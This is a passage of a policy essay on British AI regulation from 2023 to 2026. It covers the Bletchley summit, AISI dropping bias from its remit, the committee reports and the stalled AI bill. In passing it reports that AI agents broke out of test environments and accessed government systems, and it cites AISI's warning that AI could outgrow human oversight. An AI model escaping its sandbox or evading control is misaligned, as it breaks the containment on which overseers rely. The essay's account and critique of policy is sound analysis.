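The longer record also suggests that something other than attention to frontier risk was holding this work back. If Sunak's preoccupation had been the main obstacle, the prospects for people harmed by AI should have improved under a government more interested in growth. But in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found British legal protection "patchy and confused". Its examples included prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary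 action without good cause. The committee thought the government had concentrated on growth, though it had taken important steps on national security. This comparison is imperfect because funding for frontier risk continued after 2024. Still, a reluctance to burden business explains the lack of progress both before and after 2023, while attention to frontier risk explains only some of what happened in between.

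The displacement claim is partly right about ministers' resources. The summit probably delayed help for regulators by some months, but the evidence does not show that it took away money they would otherwise have had.

### The Lords committee's complaint

Critics of the frontier agenda often cite the Lords committee, which found that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities.

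The committee differed from the civil society groups, however, on what the focus on frontier risk had neglected. It mainly wanted "a more positive vision" of what large language models could do for the economy, with money for computing power, skills and university spin-outs. A minister could have met that complaint by spending more on start-ups. The committee's second priority was a stronger focus on near-term risks, many of them security matters such as cyberattacks, terrorism and child sexual abuse material. It also asked for better safeguards against discrimination and bias.

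The committee also took catastrophes seriously. It defined them as events that kill more than 1,000 people in Britain and cost tens of billions of pounds. It judged them unlikely within three years but still wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, and it thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms.

Witnesses disagreed about whether the government's AI work was balanced. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said it had remained so even though the public rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth argued that the national security problems were urgent and that the government should deal with them before thinking about opportunities. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought AI safety was important but saw the government in a "tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought its earlier work on skills and on industries disrupted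 by AI was slipping.

The committee's judgement about existential risk has held up less well than its findings about regulators. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* warned that the most capable models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. By then, AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. This does not prove that humanity is in danger, but it makes the attention to frontier risk in 2023 look less like a diversion from present harms.

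### AISI drops bias

When Sunak announced AISI in October 2023, he promised it would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich, Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would gain a new team on criminal misuse.

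Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He couldn't tell whether the government still had a plan to deal with such harms elsewhere. He also warned that inaction on bias might turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

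Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, AISI had never done much about bias, and Sunak's promise had gone largely unfulfilled before Kyle withdrew it. Research was lost only if they were wrong and AISI had been doing useful work on bias that it then stopped, though either account reflects badly on ministers.

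This is still the clearest case of a present harm losing an official place it once held. However, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, moved up the list, so Kyle was not dividing future catastrophes from present harms. Fairness, which has no police force or intelligence agency responsible for it, fell off the list. The US-based AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected on other grounds, arguing that AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory turned its attention to military and security uses of frontier AI, which carry serious risks.

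There is a case for removing bias from AISI's remit. Experts on pathogens and hacking may not be the best judges of whether a benefits system treats disabled people fairly, and the equalities regulator has the legal authority. But the change could avoid doing harm only if ministers gave that regulator the staff it lacked, and the announcement mentioned no plan to do so.

Government spending has continued to favour security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for AISI and £165 million for protection against biological threats, but £10 million a year for research into how AI will change people's jobs.

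### Who was in the room

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published a letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over data and AI, coordinated it with the TUC and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the signatories, who included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the main American and European union federations, and people associated with the Turing Institute.

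The letter's signatories called the summit a closed-door event, preoccupied with speculation about systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. They said algorithms were already getting people sacked, and lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode. They wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed, but did not ask for a particular law. Kate Bell of the TUC added that the future of AI should not be left to "tech bros and politicians".

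The agenda was less one-sided than the letter suggests. One of the four roundtables on risk on the first day covered harm to society, including bias and disrupted elections. The others dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The declaration that 28 countries signed lists fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues that need attention before it discusses frontier AI.

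The government's guest list included organisations that worked on present harms, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute, as well as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. But ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that signed the letter, complained in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that only "a very few selected representatives" of civil society took part in the main discussions. The policy institutes had better access than the unions and the groups that represent people harmed by AI. Institutes can describe these harms, such as an algorithm cutting a cleaner's hours, but the people affected did not choose them as their representatives.

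Most of the people left out had to make their case in London that week. The AI Fringe, a series of public talks and panels, ran at the British Library alongside the summit. On 31 October the letter's organisers spoke at the AI and Society Forum at the Wellcome Collection. These events covered work, rights and public services, and let many more people take part than Bletchley Park could have held, but the participants had no power over what the governments signed.

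Camrose defended the government's focus a few weeks later. He thought the choice between safety and innovation was false, since people would not adopt AI they couldn't trust, and he cited the 100 ministerial meetings as proof of wide consultation. This is a reasonable defence of holding a safety summit, but it doesn't explain why the workers whose trust he wanted had so little part in it.

Critics have good evidence that existing advisory bodies were displaced. The government disbanded the AI Council, its committee of outside experts, in July 2023 and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September. Camrose told the Lords committee that the members' terms had ended, that quarterly meetings were too slow for such a fast-moving subject, and that ministers would instead consult a pool of experts as needed. When the Bishop of Leeds asked whether AISI had any ethicists,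 Camrose did not know. An official replied that AISI would study harm to society and would need to involve ethicists, and that a couple of people from the old ethics board were now closely involved with the institute.

Camrose's explanation may well be true, since Blair and Hague had wanted to abolish the AI Council for reasons unrelated to extinction. But a standing committee can raise subjects that ministers would rather avoid, while experts in a pool have to wait to be consulted. The new advisers were also closer to frontier AI and national security than the old ones, and the Lords committee urged ministers to appoint ethicists and social scientists to AISI to balance them. This version of the displacement claim has the best support of the three, at least for 2023.

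### Whether the two agendas help each other

A minister who favours frontier risk does less damage to other priorities if work on one kind of risk also reduces the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that this is usually true and that anyone who claims a conflict should have to show it. For example, people who learn that a company can't fully control its chatbot have a reason to doubt the same company's software for sifting job applications.

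*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does today could make a later catastrophe more likely or more severe. For example, if years of AI-generated falsehoods left people unwilling to believe health officials, a pandemic would be harder to stop, whether or not AI had helped cause it. On this view, someone who cares only about humanity's survival still has a reason to care about disinformation. The civil society letter similarly claims that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

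Some policies address both frontier risk and present harms. The guide by CETaS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience showed in 2023 that the same powers could do much for both. *Guardrails for growth* covers access to frontier models, incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems, as well as liability, redress and digital rights. Its existence is some evidence that politicians can consider both subjects at once.

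The objection is that agreement on paper favours whoever has more influence over what happens next. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar point at the global level, questioning a framing in which wealthy parties in the global North decide that existential risk matters most while poorer countries live with the damage AI already does to them. In Britain, Leslie and his colleagues at the Turing Institute had asked a related question about who sets the agenda for frontier AI.

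A duty to report incidents would help a wronged claimant even if people worried about pathogens had proposed it, so the objection doesn't refute the case for cooperation. But it does identify a risk for the weaker partner, because ministers can praise a joint programme and then carry out only the half that is cheaper or that comes from people they already know.

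## Why attention to AI risk has not produced an AI law

Rishi Sunak's government acted on frontier risk within weeks in 2023, but nothing it did needed a vote in Parliament. Just before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. AISI was meant to develop that understanding first, so that legislation could follow.

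When ministers replied to the consultation on their white paper in February 2024, they accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate and made a case for binding rules on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A year earlier they had wanted to regulate only the uses of AI, so the people warning about frontier risk had changed the government's view of who might need rules. But ministers set no date, and said they would act only if voluntary measures and existing powers proved inadequate.

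Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". None of the roughly forty bills they listed was an AI bill.

Officials did start work on an AI law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cites press reports from that summer that the law was meant to turn the companies' voluntary safety promises into legal duties and make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. At the imaginary hospital, such a law would have applied to the American company that built the underlying model, but it would not have helped the patient at the back of the queue.

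### Three versions of a bill

The Blair Institute's paper, published in September 2024, comes closest to a shared position on the bill. Its six authors included Helen Margetts, the Turing Institute's director of public policy, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the former government adviser who had helped to bring about the Bletchley summit. The named contributors included the head of CETaS, an AI policy manager from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, but no one from the Ada Lovelace Institute. The authors and contributors did not necessarily agree with every point.

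Supporters of a narrow bill argued that existing regulators, with more money and expertise, could deal with most uses of AI. But no regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model that might help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen, and the bill could fill that gap. It would cover only well-resourced developers of highly capable models.

The paper advised Parliament not to define those models too precisely. The European Union's AI law used a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in training, President Biden's executive order used ten times as many, and a Californian bill used a training cost of $100 million. These thresholds are proxies for danger that can become outdated as training gets cheaper, and they can miss a small model built specifically to do harm. The paper therefore recommended that regulators and expert bodies combine several measures and update them.

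It also proposed making AISI independent in law but not a regulator, because companies would be less open with a body that could punish them. AISI would publish whether developers were complying but leave enforcement to others, which was the least settled part of the plan. Existing regulators might enforce the rules, or ministers for a time, or eventually a new regulator. The paper conceded that fines have limited effect on companies' behaviour, that Britain could hardly block a model worldwide, and that blocking it only in Britain would do little for safety.

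At one point the paper gave the lack of similar rules in America as a reason to regulate the use of AI for now, not models. That is hard to reconcile with a bill about models. Some inconsistency was likely with so many contributors, but it meant that a minister could find support in the paper for either legislating or waiting.

The three institutes' main requests, including those the Ada Lovelace Institute made in 2023 and 2024 and the Centre's proposals up to September 2025, compare as follows:

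| | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Tony Blair Institute | Ada Lovelace Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier AI, especially serious incidents and emergencies | Well-resourced developers of highly capable models, with smaller ones exempt at first | All powerful foundation models available in Britain, and AI in use across the economy |
| Regulator | Ministers with emergency powers | Existing regulators or ministers, advised by an independent AISI, and perhaps a new regulator later | Stronger sector regulators, a backstop where none exists, and an AISI with legal powers |
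| Duties | Report serious incidents, and supply information and obey directions in a crisis | Manage and report risks, building on the voluntary promises | Report large training runs and incidents, give access to models and data, and accept that regulators can block a release |
| Redress | Not part of its emergency proposals | Left to existing regulators and later laws | An ombudsman, clearer liability and a right to an explanation |

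The Ada Lovelace Institute bases its case for wider coverage on where people get hurt. A law on the newest models would not cover the software that cut the cleaner's hours, and it might not cover an older model that thousands of products depend on. In November 2025, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to offer no meaningful way to manage even systems such as ChatGPT.

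In its paper, the Blair Institute conceded much of this argument. It said that many risks depend on who uses a model and for what, and pointed out that AISI had been promised far more money than existing regulators. It thought a frontier bill was justified only if ministers also funded those regulators properly and published a timetable for dealing with other harms. It also wanted the bill to have a narrow name, such as the "frontier-AI safety bill", so that nobody would mistake it for a complete answer.

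All three institutes wanted incident reporting, and the paper put it within the bill's scope. Ministers could therefore reasonably have expected people from every camp to support a very short bill requiring developers to report serious failures to the state, but they never introduced one.

### How the bill slipped

In its paper, the Blair Institute suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, after the American election but before the European Union finished its code of practice for general-purpose models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also talked in late 2024 of legislating the following year.

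Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration, and in the same week Kyle renamed AISI. Later that month, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new administration. By June they were considering a larger bill, covering copyright as well as safety, for a later session. The consultation was still outstanding in November. In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, in effect ruled out a general AI bill but promised to legislate where she found gaps.

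No one had the job of checking existing regulation as a whole for gaps. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records the evidence that Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, gave on 25 February 2026. Chi Onwurah, an MP who joined the hearing, reminded him that a Commons committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of what existing regulation failed to cover. Narayan said he had not seen a single review of that kind. His department looked for gaps one harm at a time and had found one in online safety, where some chatbots fell outside the law. Ministers were seeking powers through the Crime and Policing Bill to bring those chatbots under the law.

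One advantage of this method is that Parliament can act on a specific danger much faster than it can agree on a theory of AI. Narayan could point to bereaved parents whose testimony had helped to persuade ministers. But the method depends on somebody noticing the harm and bringing it to the right department. These parents knew that online experiences had caused the harm, though Narayan made clear that chatbots had not. A cleaner who loses shifts because of software may never find out that it was responsible.

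Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked which regulators could stop a dangerous AI system before anyone used it. Narayan cited the legal conditions for automated decisions and said most regulators checked compliance afterwards. He thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and relied on AISI to spot problems before release. He saw no reason to give AISI a legal basis, since no other body in the world had such good access to unreleased models.

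Narayan also welcomed a change in what governments talked about. He called the Bletchley discussion "a very insular, elite conversation" about long-term questions, and had just returned from a summit in India that focused on what people were already experiencing, including risks to children and violence against women and girls. Campaigners had made much the same criticism of Bletchley in 2023. By early 2026 a minister agreed with them about what governments should discuss, but there was still no AI law.

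### A bill for human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned Narayan, published its conclusions on 14 September 2026. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Narayan attended cabinet as minister for AI. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), sets out a much larger law than Labour had promised.

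The bill would sort AI systems by risk. Low-risk ones would face few requirements, high-risk ones would need approval before use, and Parliament would ban some uses. The committee suggested subliminal techniques and some profiling as candidates for a ban, and wanted the public consulted on the details. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable care to prevent unacceptable harm to human rights. Those who had more influence over a system, or whose systems posed greater risks, would have heavier duties. A single independent body would oversee these rules, take complaints and punish offenders.

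At the imaginary hospital, the developer, the supplier and the managers would each have duties. This matters because, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights found, large developers can far too easily pass liability on to their customers, who often know less about the system and can do less to fix it. The hospital would have to tell patients that software was helping to rank them, and might need approval before switching it on. The cleaner would also gain, because the committee did not think a decision counts as human just because a person is involved somewhere in the process. Her employer therefore could not rely on a manager who approves the rota without reading it.

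The proposals leave difficult questions open. Prior approval is only as reliable as the evidence it rests on, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had found in its own research that no test can prove a general-purpose model safe. A single body would also need to know about hospitals, prisons and workplaces, or work closely with the regulators that do. The Blair Institute had preferred to strengthen those regulators first. Even so, the committee was right that patients and workers should not have to work out which of several regulators is responsible before complaining.

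The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, does not fit the usual division between the camps. He had also proposed a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, and evidently saw no contradiction between protecting benefit claimants and worrying about AI that nobody could control. A day after the committee's proposals appeared, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the ban and that the government had said it was not the right approach. Ministers also made no promise of a rights bill.

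At Labour's party conference that autumn, Narayan argued against legislating on the grounds that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but that doesn't ban training or protect anyone in Britain from a model trained in California.

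The minister was less dismissive in private correspondence that the Commons later published. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left a bill possible without committing him to anything.

The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November. On 17 November, ten signatories wrote to Burnham to complain that it had not arrived. Their letter, reproduced in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), asked for duties at every stage of an AI system's life, bans on uses incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator with enough money and power. It also asked ministers to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain had signed in 2024.

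None of the four institutes signed the letter. The signatories came mainly from campaign and legal groups, including Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE, Privacy International and the Public Law Project. Gina Neff of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre also signed, although she had contributed to the Blair Institute's paper two years earlier. The institutes' absence suggests that by late 2026 campaigners were making the public case for a rights bill without them. It doesn't show that the institutes opposed the letter, much of which is close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute has wanted since 2023.

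The government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This was essentially the position of the March 2023 white paper. Lord Wood of Anfield had also answered a question about superintelligence in the House of Lords in September by saying that regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

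### Human control and the Manchester Compact

Ten days later Burnham put frontier risk back at the top of the agenda. AISI had written to him on 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It was highly uncertain how far the process would go, but AISI believed AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees.

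Burnham also had more immediate worries. Hackers had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and he said the speed of the attack suggested that AI had helped them. In the same exchange, reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

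His main principle was that humans must always keep control of AI. He wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes them. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the dangers. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

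The Centre for Long-Term Resilience could support nearly all of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute could support the reporting and the independent checks, but none of the guardrails mentions discrimination or redress for people harmed by AI systems. That is a large omission, because a parliamentary committee had asked for exactly those protections two months earlier.

When the committee asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reports. He hoped for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. On 2 December a British bill still had no timetable. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that his plans could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

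There is a serious argument for his order of events. Companies based in America or China build most of the leading models, and a British rule can do little about a training run in Texas. If several large economies agree on the same tests, a developer will find it harder to play them off against one another. But the G20 includes America and China, and an agreement that satisfies them both within a year may be weak. Britain also doesn't have to wait for it. It could require any company that sells a model there to report serious incidents, and change the details later to match an international standard.

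The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had recommended working on domestic measures and a global convention at the same time. It wanted the domestic measures in the short and medium term, and asked for evidence on the convention. Its report, published twelve days before Burnham spoke, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and weak protection for whistleblowers. Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed the committee's. He also asked whether the companies would accept them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI for safety.

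### Investment, America, scope and time

Campaigners usually blame the delay on a government that put business first. The Open Rights Group's petition page, *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, says that Starmer gave in to pressure from large technology companies and pursued growth at the expense of people's rights. The page offers no evidence of the pressure. But the preference for growth is well documented and predates Starmer, and it accounts for the whole period better than any other explanation. The 2023 white paper warned against stifling innovation, Starmer's government commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the Joint Committee found in 2026 that growth was still the focus.

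Fear of deterring investors explains the lack of a broad law better than the lack of a narrow one. A regime of approvals and bans might put investors off, but they seem less likely to leave Britain because OpenAI has to report a serious accident. Labour's original bill would have applied to a handful of companies and turned promises they had already made into duties. Staff of three large AI companies had helped with the Blair Institute's paper on the bill, and by November 2026 Burnham was saying that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

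American pressure explains the narrow bill's fate better, at least in 2025. Ministers delayed the bill just as Trump dismantled the American rules they might have matched, and when Britain wanted a technology deal with his government. The pressure needn't have involved a threat, because ministers depend on American models, chips and investment and can work out what might cause offence. When Lord Rook asked Narayan in February 2026 whether Britain was tying itself to the United States, Narayan called the country a key ally and listed the other governments he had just met. But American pressure can't explain why Sunak refused to legislate in 2023, when Biden was making American developers report on their most advanced models.

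Disagreement over scope also hurt the chances of a law, though the institutes were closer than their reputations suggest. A narrow bill is hard to keep narrow because MPs and peers can propose amendments. In the spring of 2025, the Lords held up a data bill for weeks by repeatedly adding protections for artists whose work AI companies use. Ministers could reasonably expect an AI bill to attract similar demands on copyright, bias and children. They planned a bigger bill instead, which needed agreement on more subjects, and then gave that up as well. This may be why even incident reporting, on which hardly anyone disagreed, never reached Parliament on its own.

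A shortage of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation. Since 2024 ministers have found time to relax the rules on automated decisions and to seek new powers over chatbots. They are also taking the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through Parliament, under which hospitals, water companies and other essential services will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully deal with AI, but the government could draft a similar reporting duty for AI developers. Changes of prime minister and technology secretary caused some delay, because new ministers tend to review what they inherit, but that explains only months of a three-year delay.

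AISI's success has also made it easier for the government to put off legislating. Sunak created it partly so that a law could follow, but because companies let it test their models, Narayan could tell Parliament that its legal status needed no reform. The Commons business committee disagreed, pointing out that voluntary access does not guarantee that a company will hand over its next model, disclose an accident, or hold back a release when AISI thinks the model is dangerous and the company does not.
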